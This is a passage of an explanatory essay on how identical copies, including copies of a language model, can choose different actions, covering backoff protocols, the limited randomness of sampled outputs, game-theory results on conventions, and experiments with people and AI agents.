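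Those figures compare settled roles with one particular shared strategy, but no shared strategy can match settled roles. In *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph*, Bonamy, Pilipczuk and Sereni (2020) proved that, for any number of places *n*, players who share a strategy take at least 2⁻³⁶ × *n* steps longer on average. A stronger bound holds for large *n*. According to Cembrano and colleagues, the best shared strategy then takes at least 0.6389*n* steps, and the Anderson–Weber strategy takes about 0.8289*n*. Settled roles take about 0.5*n*, so the best shared strategy takes between about 28% and 66% longer.

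Cembrano and colleagues also showed that the Anderson–Weber strategy is never optimal with four or more places, settling a question that had been open since 1990. In their improved strategy, where a player begins a third consecutive tour depends on where the first two began. If they began in the same place, the third begins there too, and if not, it begins somewhere else. With four places, this saves less than a thousandth of a step.

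### What retrying buys

Copies can reduce the 50% failure rate in the XOR game if they are able to try again. If they draw fresh bits each round, they succeed after two rounds on average, and their chance of failing ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Larger groups take much longer to reach a round in which everyone chooses a different action. Three players with three actions need 4.5 rounds on average, five players with five actions need 26, and ten players with ten actions need about 2,756. Players can finish much sooner if each keeps its action after a round in which nobody else chose it, but they are then using the history of play as well as randomness.

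In the crossing game, retrying lets the robots collide less often if they accept more delay. Suppose they draw again whenever both yield, waiting carries no penalty, and a collision ends the game. If each robot proceeds with probability *p* in each round, the average payoff per robot is (3 − 7*p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Probability of proceeding | Chance of an eventual collision | Average payoff | Average rounds |
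|---|---|---|---|
| 3/14 | 12% | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| 1/10 | 5.3% | 1.21 | 5.3 |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 1.47 | 50 |

As *p* falls towards zero, the payoff approaches the 1.5 that settled roles would give, but the wait grows without limit. Delay matters for real robots, so the best *p* depends on how bad a minute's delay is compared with a crash.

Computer networks solve a similar problem when many devices share one channel. A message gets through if only one device is sending, but if two or more send at once, their messages collide and all fail. Metcalfe and Boggs describe such a network in *Ethernet*. It has no central control, so the devices have to decide among themselves which one sends next.

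The ideal rule would be the one for choosing a single volunteer. If *Q* devices are waiting, each should send with probability 1/*Q*, and each attempt then succeeds at least 37% of the time. Metcalfe and Boggs calculated that a busy network with 256 devices would have an efficiency of 1/e, again about 37%, for the shortest messages and 95% for long ones (recounted in Mogul 2019). Long messages do better because a device that wins the channel sends its whole message, so the contest takes up a smaller share of the time.

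A device usually doesn't know how many others are waiting, but its own collisions are a clue. Under binary exponential backoff, a device sends a message that has collided *k* times with probability 1/2ᵏ at each step. Two new messages that arrive together are therefore sent immediately and collide. Each device then sends with probability 1/2 at the next step, which is the best mix for the XOR game, and with probability 1/4 if they collide again. Both devices have the same record of collisions, so only their separate random draws can let one message through before the other.

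The rule works less well when many messages arrive at once. With *N* simultaneous messages, the share of steps that carry a successful message falls in proportion to 1/log *N*, according to *Fully Energy-Efficient Randomized Backoff* (2023). Protocols that listen to other activity on the channel and adjust to it, which this rule does not do, can keep the share constant.

Two copies that keep retrying will almost certainly separate eventually, but a system that keeps receiving new copies may never clear its backlog. David Aldous proved in 1987 that binary exponential backoff is unstable when new messages arrive at random, however low the rate, and conjectured that the same is true of every backoff rule. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026) proved the conjecture in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*. They showed that under any rule where a message's chance of being sent depends only on how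 often it has collided, the average time until the channel is next clear of waiting messages is infinite.

Ethernet works anyway because it adds two limits to the basic rule. Goldberg and Lapinskas explain that the original version limited the network to 1,024 queues, with only the message at the front of each queue competing for the channel. It also discarded any message that had collided 16 times. This loses messages, but it is enough by itself to make any backoff rule stable.

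## What copies of one language model do when their choices must differ

Copies of a language model get their randomness from sampling. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt can choose differently only if their draws differ.

The temperature setting determines how much those draws matter. Suppose a model must answer A or B in a single token, and at temperature 1 it is four times as likely to answer A as B. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, making it 16 to 1, and doubling the temperature takes its square root, making it 2 to 1.

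| Temperature | Chance of A | Chance that two copies differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 11% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% |

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and copies in *Theory of Scene* never completed a task that required them to choose different targets. Hosted models, however, can give different answers to the same prompt even under supposedly deterministic settings, as Żatuchin (2026) notes in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*.

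A model that reasons before it answers samples many tokens, and any of them can decide the outcome. The reasoning may already have settled the choice before the model writes its final A or B.

### How fair a model's coin is

Two copies do best in the XOR game if each tosses a fair coin, but models told to toss a fair coin often give biased results. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times each, at temperature 1 and with reasoning switched off. The last column of the table below applies the formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) to their results for English prompts.

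| Model | Share of the more frequent side | Chance that two copies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 46% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 42% |
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 27% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |

A moderately biased coin lowers the copies' success rate only slightly, because the rate equals 1/2 − 2(*p* − 1/2)². A 70–30 split lowers it by 8 percentage points. The loss becomes serious when a model nearly always gives the same answer, as several of these models did.

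The language of the prompt changed the results a great deal. GPT 5.1 was close to fair in Chinese, at 54% to 46%, but gave one side 98% of the time in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered "tails" in English but answered "heads" 90% of the time in French. Two copies of Claude would therefore never differ if both had the English prompt. If one had the French prompt instead, this irrelevant difference between their prompts would make them differ 90% of the time, even though neither copy would be randomizing well.

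Models also do badly at simulating biased coins. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for a number that should be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, making 1,000 separate requests to each. Two copies that followed this instruction would differ 42% of the time. Eight of the models missed the target by 0.27 to 0.32, about the same error as answering 1 every time. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the error was at most 0.16. A model writing a long list can correct for too many earlier 1s, which a copy that chooses only once cannot do.

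Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found similar biases in models that reason. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, and to choose each equally often so that an attacker could not predict which came next. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected server B 41% of the time and its least favoured server about 0.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of calls and B in nearly all the rest. At those rates, two copies would pick different servers about 42% of the time, compared with 75% if they chose uniformly.

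Raising the temperature did not fix the problem in tests on smaller Qwen models. They kept favouring the same numbers up to temperature 2, and above that they often failed to produce a usable answer. Training after pretraining seems to make the bias worse. When asked for a random digit without reasoning, the finished version of Qwen3-8B put 66% of the probability on one digit, while the version with only pretraining put no more than 14% on any digit.

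Language models have trouble producing randomness, but Gu and colleagues found that strong models could convert a random number supplied to them into a draw from a simple distribution. A designer can therefore give each copy its own number from an ordinary random number generator, or let each copy call a generator itself.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, get better results without a generator by telling the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose. The model might add up the numerical codes of the characters and take A if the total is odd. This can make the choice nearly even when the characters are biased. If each code is independently odd 70% of the time, the total of 16 codes is odd half the time, to within one part in a million. Without the string, DeepSeek-R1's error on a two-way choice that should have been even was like that of a coin that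 lands on the same side about three times in four. With the string, the error fell by 92%, so two copies would differ roughly 49% of the time, up from roughly 37%.

But the characters are not fully independent. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its "random" strings with the same eight characters. Six other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, strongly favoured some characters over others. Repeated strings are the bigger problem for copies that need to differ. Summing can average out a preference for certain characters, but two copies that write the same string and process it in the same way will make the same choice.

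### Copies in one-shot games

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in their one-shot games without communication. Two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. The other 11 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each two-player trial, the experimenters showed two instances of one model the payoff table, told each that the other player was running the same model, and asked each to maximize its own reward. The instances had separate random seeds. The games had two to ten actions, and the experimenters ran each game 12 to 30 times. They also rotated the names of the actions to see how much scores depended on a model's bias toward a particular name or position.

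Each copy replied with a probability for every action, and the experimenters calculated the pair's expected payoff from the two replies. This made the game easier for models that cannot randomize evenly, because a copy that wrote "50% A, 50% B" was scored as if it had tossed a fair coin.

The score compares the pair's joint payoff with three benchmarks. It is 1 for the best possible outcome, 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 for the worst possible outcome. In the XOR game the only symmetric equilibrium is the one where both players toss fair coins, so:

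score = 2 × (chance of different choices) − 1

A score of −0.5 therefore means that the copies differ only a quarter of the time. The table gives scores averaged over the different numbers of actions. "Anti-coordination" is the game in which the copies must make different choices.

| Game | What the players face | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-coordination | Both gain by choosing differently | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 |
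| Chicken | Each wants to hold firm, but it is worst if both do | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different actions | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, some sharply negative |
| Coordination | Both gain by matching | 0.86 to 1.00 | Best ones close to the hosted models |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating together pays most but is risky | 0.86 to 1.00 | Best ones 0.7 to 0.9 |
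| Public goods | Both benefit from contributions, which cost the giver | 0.47 to 0.60 | Best ones 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 0.47 to 0.60 | Most 0.2 to 0.65 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did even better, scoring a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven games. Among the open-weight models, size made no consistent difference. Gemma 3 12B was one of the best at stag hunt and public goods but scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination.

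The same model scored 0.76 in Chicken. The stable outcomes in Chicken also require the players to choose differently, but the payoff when both yield is not very low, so two cautious copies can score well without dividing the roles. The anti-coordination game has no such compromise, so it is the better test of whether copies can take different roles.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested teams of four to six agents, but only with open-weight models because of the cost. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 in a congestion game, where everyone does worse as more agents choose the same resource. With three actions, its score fell slightly below 0, and most other models did worse. They conclude that what helps copies in pairs does not carry over well to teams. That may be true of the smaller models, but the two models that did best in pairs never played the team games.

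### Did the copies know which player they were?

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the results to copies reasoning alike, which helps them match but gives them no way to differ. They write that the copies had symmetric information and no "external signal or player index to break the tie". This explanation fits the open-weight models that scored below −0.5, but not the hosted models.

Two copies with the same prompt differ at most half the time on average in the XOR game, so their expected score cannot exceed 0. Gemini averaged 0.89 over the seven two-action games. Even if it was perfect in the other six, its XOR score must have been at least about 0.2, so its copies differed at least about 60% of the time. With at most 30 trials, a score of 0.2 could be luck, but the actual score may have been higher.

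In games with more than two actions, copies with identical prompts can average above 0 by picking at random. If a pair scores 1 whenever its picks differ and −1 when they match, and each copy picks uniformly at random from *k* actions, the average score is 1 − 2/*k*. No other distribution shared by both copies gives a higher average. The limit is therefore 0 with two actions, 0.33 with three and 0.8 with ten. GPT-5.6 Luna's average of at least 0.86 exceeds the limit even for the largest game.

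GPT-5.6 Luna also probably did not come close to those limits by randomizing. When Żatuchin asked it 200 times for six random numbers between 1 and 49, it gave only eight different sets, and it gave one of them half the time. Żatuchin did not rule out that the provider was returning stored answers. The copies in the games probably received different inputs.

The two copies most likely differed in their player labels. Sinishaw and colleagues do not print the prompt, but they write that each trial queried the two instances "as Players 1 and 2". A payoff table also makes such labels hard to avoid, because each cell lists two payoffs and a player has to know which is its own and whether it is choosing the row or the column. If the prompt told each copy which player it was, the copies could earn a perfect score by following a shared rule that gave each player a different action. To remove the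 labels, the experimenters would have had to rewrite the table so that each copy saw its own payoffs first and believed it was choosing the row.

Rotating the action names may also have led the copies to choose differently. If the two copies in a trial saw the actions in different orders, a habit of taking the first one would have led them to different actions. But that habit should also have helped the smaller models, whose copies usually made the same choice.

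If the prompts did contain player labels, all 13 models had a way to break the tie, and the hosted models used it while several of the smaller ones did not. The results would then measure how well a model turns a label into a role, and would provide little evidence about what copies can do by reasoning about their shared identity. Running the games again with prompts that match letter for letter would show whether the labels made the difference. If they did, the hosted models' scores in the two-action anti-coordination game should drop to 0 or below.

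The battle of the sexes shows that symmetric information cannot be the whole explanation. In a typical version, both players want to choose the same action, but one gets 3 from matching on A and 2 from matching on B, while the other gets 2 from A and 3 from B. The payoffs distinguish the copies, yet Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. A simple rule such as "choose the action that could give me more" would produce this result, because one copy would choose A and the other B. The copies would then fail because they acted on a difference they should ignore, or use only to decide whose favourite to choose.

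The experimenters told every model that its partner was a copy, so the games also don't measure how much that information affected the results. That would require a comparison group of models told nothing about their partners.

### Guessing a number together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), like *LoopBench* (2025), gives copies of a model repeated chances to make different choices. In each round, every agent in a group guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

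Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 84. If all guess 8, the total of 80 is too low. If all guess 9, the total of 90 is too high. Agents that always make the same guess will alternate between 8 and 9, and can hit the target only if it is a multiple of ten. To reach 84, six agents must guess 8 while four guess 9.

They can do this without fixed roles. If each agent tossed its own fair coin to choose between 8 and 9, exactly four would pick 9 about 21% of the time, so the group would take about five rounds on average. A target of 81 is harder because exactly one agent must guess 9. Fair coins produce that result 1% of the time, so the agents would have to use the feedback to find a better probability of guessing 9.

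Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, with 3 to 15 agents per group and temperatures from 0 to 1. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. This gain is modest if the agents at temperature 0 were exact copies, since ten exact copies could reach only one target in ten. The agents may have differed slightly even at temperature 0, because hosted models can vary in their output at that setting.

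The main experiment compared three prompts, each tested on 200 groups of ten agents at temperature 1. The plain prompt explained the game and told the agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent in a group a different persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and also told the agents to think about what the others might guess, consider whether others were guessing high or low, and adjust to complement them.

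GPT-4.1's success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, but its behaviour did. With personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than others, and the instruction to think about the other agents increased the number of such groups further. Riedl also measured how well three agents' current guesses, taken together, predicted the group's next error. They did so reliably only under the third prompt, which Riedl interprets as a sign that the agents had settled into stable, complementary roles. The evidence that such complementary behaviour helped groups succeed is weaker, because the estimated effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

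Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per prompt. These are the shares of groups that found the target:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Gaps of a few points could be chance, but personas probably helped Gemini and Qwen3. Adding an instruction to think about the other agents did not clearly help any model, and three of the four did worse with it than with personas alone.

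A persona gives each copy a different input, much as the French prompt did for Claude. A persona is weaker than a public player label, because no agent knows the others' personas and nobody can say in advance that the engineer should guess high. Riedl found that neither any particular persona nor the variety of personas in a group had a significant effect on success, as one would expect if personas worked simply by making the inputs different.

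Groups could fail even when their agents differed. With the plain prompt, the agents differed measurably in 86% of the Llama 3.1 8B groups, but only 11% of those groups succeeded. Most kept overshooting and then overcorrecting. The guesses have to differ by the right total amount, and agents that all react too strongly to "too high" will miss the target even if their guesses differ.

Thinking about the others also created a problem for Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering. Its agents sometimes found that 8 was too low and 9 too high, treated this as a contradiction, and repeatedly reread the instructions. Others reasoned that their partners might be changing their guesses too, and got stuck in a loop trying to predict them. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction to repeat the last guess if an agent reconsidered more than once.

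Every group that got the instruction to think about the others also got personas. The experiment therefore cannot show whether predicting one's partners helps copies that differ only in their random draws.

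## Repeated play and the use of precedent

Copies that meet more than once can reuse the result of a round in which they happened to choose different actions. Suppose two copies play the XOR game several times, and in the first round one draws A and the other draws B. Each copy's input now includes a record of that round. One copy has "I took A, my partner took B" and the other has the reverse. If both follow the rule "repeat your last action", they differ in every later round without drawing again.

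If both agents choose the same role, the round fails and both have the same record of it, so only fresh random draws can separate them.

### Attainable strategies

Crawford and Haller worked out how well players can do by using their shared past in this way. Their players want the same outcomes and play the same game repeatedly, but have no common language for describing it. As with the scrambled buttons, one player's "top" may be the other's "bottom", and nothing marks either player as first or second.

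Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, give two conditions for a strategy to be attainable by such players. The strategy must treat a player's actions alike until something distinguishes them, and players in undistinguished positions must follow the same strategy. An optimal attainable strategy earns the most over all the rounds of any that meets both conditions.

The limits on treating actions differently loosen as play goes on. At the start, a player has two buttons and no reason to treat them differently. After a match, both players can single out one button as "the button I pressed when we matched". Crawford and Haller show that optimal play within these limits is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its plan after any history.

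### Two actions

In the matching game with scrambled buttons, each player can only press a button at random in the first round, so they match half the time. After a match, they can press the same buttons again and match every time.

After a miss, each player can stay with its button or switch, and they match only if exactly one of them switches. This is the XOR game with "stay" and "switch" as the moves. Since the players' positions are still alike, they can do no better than each toss a coin.

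The optimal rule is therefore to randomize evenly until the first success and then hold on to it. The same rule and the same numbers apply to copies in the XOR game. The chance of having no success after *t* rounds is 1/2ᵗ, so over *N* rounds:

expected successes = *N* − 1 + 1/2ᴺ

Players who repeat the roles from their first success lose only about one round on average before reaching it, however long the series. Over ten rounds, they therefore succeed about 9 times on average, compared with 5 for players who toss a coin every time.

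Larger groups whose members must all choose different actions gain even more from remembering earlier rounds. Suppose a player who is alone on an action keeps it, while the rest draw again at random from the unclaimed actions. Three players with three actions then need about 2.6 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 if everyone redraws from all the actions each round. Five players with five actions need about 3.5 instead of 26.

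### Three actions

With three unmarked buttons, two players who want to match succeed in the first round only a third of the time, but they can use a miss to match from the next round on. Under a rule proposed by Crawford and Haller and quoted by Goyal and Janssen, each player responds to a miss by ruling out the button it pressed and the button that would have matched its partner's. Both then press the remaining button in every later round.

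Suppose the buttons open three doors, and in the first round the first player opens the east door while the second opens the west. The players share no names for the doors, but both can identify the north door as the one nobody opened, so they meet there in the second round and every later one.

| Rounds | Two actions, history ignored | Two actions, history used | Three actions, history used |
|---|---|---|---|
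| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.03 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.00 | 9.33 |

A third button helps players who meet more than once, although it hurts those who meet only once. When a round with two buttons fails, each player has used one, so neither button stands out and the players remain deadlocked. When a round with three buttons fails, one button is left that neither player used, and both can choose it in the next round.

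However, the rule distinguishes only between actions, not between players. Both players follow the same instructions and finish at the same door. Copies in the XOR game already have shared names for their actions, and a door that both can identify doesn't help them because they need to go to different doors.

### Why a worse action can be worth taking

Crawford and Haller also found games in which players should sometimes begin with a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. Playing it may create a useful precedent.

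Adding a third action, C, to the XOR game shows how this can help. If exactly one copy takes C, both get 0.4, and if both take it, both get nothing. In a single round, C is worse than tossing a fair coin between A and B, whatever the partner does. Against a partner who takes A or B, the coin toss earns 0.5 on average and C earns 0.4. Against a partner who takes C, the coin toss earns 0.4 and C earns nothing.

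With two rounds to play, a lone C has a second use, because it gives the copies different records. In the second round they can follow the rule "whoever took C now takes A, and the other takes B", which always succeeds. If each copy takes C with probability *c* in the first round and otherwise tosses a fair coin between A and B, its expected total is:

1.25 + 0.3*c* − 1.05*c*²

This is greatest when *c* is 1/7, at about 1.27, a small improvement on 1.25. The precedent helps more when there are more rounds to use it in. Over a very long series, the copies do best to take C about 21% of the time until they separate, which cuts their average total loss from 1 to about 0.86. If the payoff for a lone C were zero, they would do best never to take it.

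### The same problem one level up

After two copies choose different roles by luck in the XOR game, they will differ again if both keep their roles or both swap. Crawford and Haller note that players can either repeat a successful pair of actions or alternate between it and the other one. Goyal and Janssen object that players who choose individually cannot tell which of these rules the other has in mind. If one keeps its role and the other swaps, they choose the same action.

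Bhaskar makes the same objection with a payoff table for two rounds of the game. The entries below give each player's expected number of successes.

| | Keep | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1.25, 1.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Swap | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.25, 1.25 |

The first round succeeds half the time under any convention. If the players share a convention, the second round succeeds whenever the first did, and half the time otherwise, which makes 3/4. If their conventions clash, the second round fails whenever the first succeeded, which leaves 1/4. (Bhaskar's preprint prints 1.5 in place of 1.25, but it also gives the chance of second-round success as 3/4, and 1/2 + 3/4 is 1.25.)

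The table is a matching game with conventions in place of actions. Players who cannot agree on a convention can choose one by tossing a coin, but then they average 1.0, the same as if they ignored the first round and tossed coins twice. The two plans produce the same behaviour because a player who keeps or swaps with equal probability takes A or B with equal probability, whatever happened before.

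With three unmarked buttons this difficulty disappears. After a match, the players can be sure of matching again only by repeating it, because nothing distinguishes the other two buttons. After a miss, they can be sure of matching only by both pressing the button that neither has used. Goyal and Janssen accept that well-meaning players could each work this out alone. But they find a unique best rule only with three actions, and with five for some rates of discounting the future. With four, for example, a miss leaves two buttons that the players have used and two that they haven't. Choosing at random within either pair succeeds half the time, so neither pair is a better choice.

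Goyal and Janssen attribute the difficulty to what they call the projection problem, which is that any finite record fits infinitely many patterns. Two players who have matched five times in a row may be following a plan to repeat the same actions forever or a plan to change in the sixth round. More observations rule out some patterns but still leave infinitely many.

Even "do the same as last time" can be ambiguous. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and the one from the north end goes first. If they switch ends and meet there again, the precedent could mean that the same robot goes first or that the robot from the north does, and these are now different robots. Goyal and Janssen construct a stranger case, adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which two players' words for the actions swap meanings at a certain date. After that, each player repeats what it regards as the same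 action and sees the other change.

Careful statistical learning doesn't remove the problem either. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict each other correctly, provided that their initial beliefs give some probability to what the partner is really doing. Goyal and Janssen show that players can fail to coordinate when this condition isn't met. For example, a player's partner may always take the same action, while the player is certain that the partner will change some day and thinks each round that a change now is more likely than not. The evidence never corrects this belief, and the two never coordinate. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players can learn a convention only if they already share another convention about how to read the past.

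### Letting a conflict of interest decide

Bhaskar argues that players should find it easier to agree on a convention when they disagree a little about the roles. Suppose they play two rounds and value both equally. In each round, one role pays 2 and the other pays 1, but both players get nothing if they choose the same action. Keeping the first-round roles and swapping them are no longer equally good, because the choice between them changes what is at stake in the first round.

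If the players keep their roles after a successful first round, the one with the better role earns 4 in total and the other earns 2. If they swap, both earn 3. If the first round fails, under either arrangement they then play the one-shot random equilibrium, which is worth 2/3 to each. These payoffs determine how often each player tries for the better role in the first round.

| | Tries for the better role | First-round success | Expected total payoff |
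|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot play, repeated | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| Keep roles after a split | 5/7 | 20/49 | 1.62 |
| Swap roles after a split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.83 |

When the first round permanently decides who gets the better role, both players try for it more often and so collide more often. When they expect to swap roles, they behave as if they had no conflict. Swapping therefore gives both players a higher payoff, and Bhaskar assumes that players who can see a single best symmetric equilibrium will play it. He calls swapping the egalitarian convention and keeping the same roles the bourgeois convention.

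Swapping is also better in the crossing game, but there the gain comes from fewer collisions. Over two rounds, the equilibrium chance of a first-round split is 48% if the robots will keep their roles and 41% if they will swap. But robots that expect to swap proceed less often, so they collide 8% of the time in the first round instead of 16%. Each earns 1.07 in total under swapping and 0.96 under keeping. Bhaskar shows that swapping is better in every two-action game of this kind played twice, even where it makes a split less likely.

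This way of selecting a convention is less convincing over longer series. With four equally valued rounds, the players get equal totals if each has the better role twice, which they can arrange in three ways after the first split. Bhaskar finds that discounting future payoffs usually breaks such ties when the number of rounds is fixed. In an endless game, the best convention is unique only if a payoff loses at least half its value with each round of delay. More patient players have infinitely many ways to share the better role equally.

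Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, calculated the most equal schedule when payoffs lose a twelfth of their value each round and 20 rounds remain. The player who gets the better role first gives it up for four rounds, takes it back for three, gives it up for two, takes it back for four, and continues to alternate irregularly until the end. The schedule changes with the number of rounds left. It is unique, but players would be very unlikely to find it independently.

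The link between equality and speed is more robust than the selection of any exact schedule. Kuzmics and colleagues study an endlessly repeated game in which one role pays 1 and the other pays 0. They prove that in any symmetric equilibrium, neither role can be worth more than 3/4 on average, even to extremely patient players. More patient players are hurt less by each round of delay, but they also hold out longer for the good role, so a long contest still harms them.

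### Whether exact copies face the objection

This problem is much smaller for exact copies than for strangers. If *f* contains the rule "after a split, keep your role", both copies keep their roles, even though "swap" would have worked equally well. Bhaskar argues that players cannot single out either of two options just because one is labelled red and the other green. But if two agents are certain to have the same preference, an arbitrary preference for red is enough to single it out.

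The rule in *f* still has to be a good one. After one copy takes A and the other takes B, a deterministic procedure can respond in four ways:

| Copy that took A | Copy that took B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | They keep their roles and succeed |
| B | A | They swap and succeed |
| A | A | They fail |
| B | B | They fail |

A copy that reasons "A worked, so we should use A" follows the third row. Copies that share a procedure will all follow the same row, but that row may not be one of the first two.

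Copies of a language model need independent random draws to split into different roles in the first round, but continued random draws can then make them follow different conventions. Suppose two copies each sample their reasoning and keep their role with probability *k*, and otherwise swap. They choose the same convention with probability *k*² + (1 − *k*)², which is 82% if each keeps its role 90% of the time and 50% if neither has a preference. A designer can avoid this problem by writing the convention into both prompts.

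A clash also does less harm than it seems to, because both copies still have a record of the original split. They can fall back on a rule such as "whoever took A in the first split takes A", and once both follow it, they no longer rely on chance to take different roles.

Bhaskar's reason for swapping roles is weaker when one owner controls both copies and cares about their total payoff. The owner can have each copy try for the better role half the time in the first round, whether they will keep or swap roles afterward. Both conventions then earn the same total, so the owner can pick either one. Swapping is still better when each copy pursues its own payoff.

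### People with no shared names

Experiments have tested whether people find these rules for themselves. Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, had people play matching games twice. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, many participants played optimally when there were three actions, but most did not when there were nine. Blume and Gneezy conclude that people may miss the optimal strategy even when it is unique, and that irrelevant information and the complexity of the task can both make it harder to find.

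In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, Blume and Gneezy (2010) separated two reasons for such failures. They showed participants a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. Two players won if they picked the same sector. The experimenters rotated the disc at random for each player and sometimes flipped it over, so the players could not coordinate by choosing "the top sector".

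In one version, exactly one white sector lies between the two black sectors. Two players who both pick that white sector always match. If they don't notice it, they match half the time by picking a black sector at random and a third of the time by picking a white one at random. A player who notices the special white sector must also judge whether the partner has. If the partner would otherwise pick a black sector, the special sector is the better choice only when the partner picks it more than a third of the time.

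Blume and Gneezy then ran five sessions of 30 people each, in which participants played some rounds with a partner and some with themselves. In the rounds with themselves, they chose twice, each time from a freshly rotated disc. Some participants failed to coordinate even with themselves, so they had probably not noticed the special sector. Participants also played differently with a partner than with themselves, which suggests that some had noticed the sector but doubted that their partner would.

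Playing against oneself is about as close as an experiment with people can come to playing against an exact copy. Copies that know they are copies avoid the second kind of failure, because any distinction one finds, the other finds too. They can still fail in the first way, because if one overlooks the special sector, so does the other.

A player's earlier choices can also reveal what they have noticed. In another part of the experiment, some players could take an outside option instead of playing, worth at least as much as matching on black sectors. Turning it down made sense only for someone aiming at the special sector. Participants who learned that their partner had turned it down were more likely to pick that sector than participants in the ordinary game.

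### People taking turns

Kuzmics and colleagues studied the division of roles directly, in 13 sessions at Caltech in 2010. In each round, two participants each pressed a button marked H or L. If they pressed different buttons, the one who pressed H got 30 points and the other got 10 (or 1 in one session). If they pressed the same button, both got nothing. Each pair stayed together for one match, which lasted either 20 rounds or until a dice roll ended it, with a 1 in 12 chance after each round. Participants played ten matches, each with a new, anonymous partner.

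Once the two players in a pair had chosen differently from each other for the first time, they did so again in 93% of later rounds. In 81% of cases, the pair began taking turns immediately and continued without error until the end of the match. In one session, players saw the difference between their running totals, which was meant to encourage them to compensate whoever was behind, but 74% of pairs still took turns perfectly.

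This answers the objection for people in practice, but it also supports part of the objection. The participants had no chance to agree on turn-taking, and many other schedules would have shared the points about equally. They apparently brought the convention with them, as Goyal and Janssen say learners must. Kuzmics and colleagues attribute turn-taking's appeal to its simplicity. A player who takes turns needs only three internal states, one for randomizing and one for each role, and no strategy with fewer can be efficient for patient players.

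The sessions also support Bhaskar's account of what happens before the first split. When the roles were worth 30 points and 1 point, players in the one-shot equilibrium would press H about 97% of the time and split in only 6% of rounds. The participants pressed H 49% of the time, which gives a 50% chance of a split. This is consistent with players expecting to take turns and so having little reason to compete for the first 30 points, but only ten people took part in that session.

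Groups of three did worse. When participants saw only their own payoffs, they chose three different buttons in 34% of the rounds after their group's first success. The figure rose to 68% when they could see the others' choices from that point on. Even then, only 30% of groups went straight into a perfect rotation. Three players can rotate in several ways, and a player who cannot see the others' choices has little chance of working out which one they are following. When the roles paid 30, 20 and 10, the successful groups settled on keeping one player in the role that paid 20 while the other two swapped.

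### Language models on a ring

*LoopBench*, published in December 2025, gives copies of a language model a record of play and a place to write down their thoughts on it. The agents form a ring of 3, 5 or 11, and in each round every agent picks one of two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, they can't all succeed, and the best possible result leaves one pair of neighbours with the same colour.

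If all the agents start with the same colour and follow the obvious rule of switching when their neighbours' colour matches their own, they all switch together in every round. They end up with different colours only if some stay while others switch.

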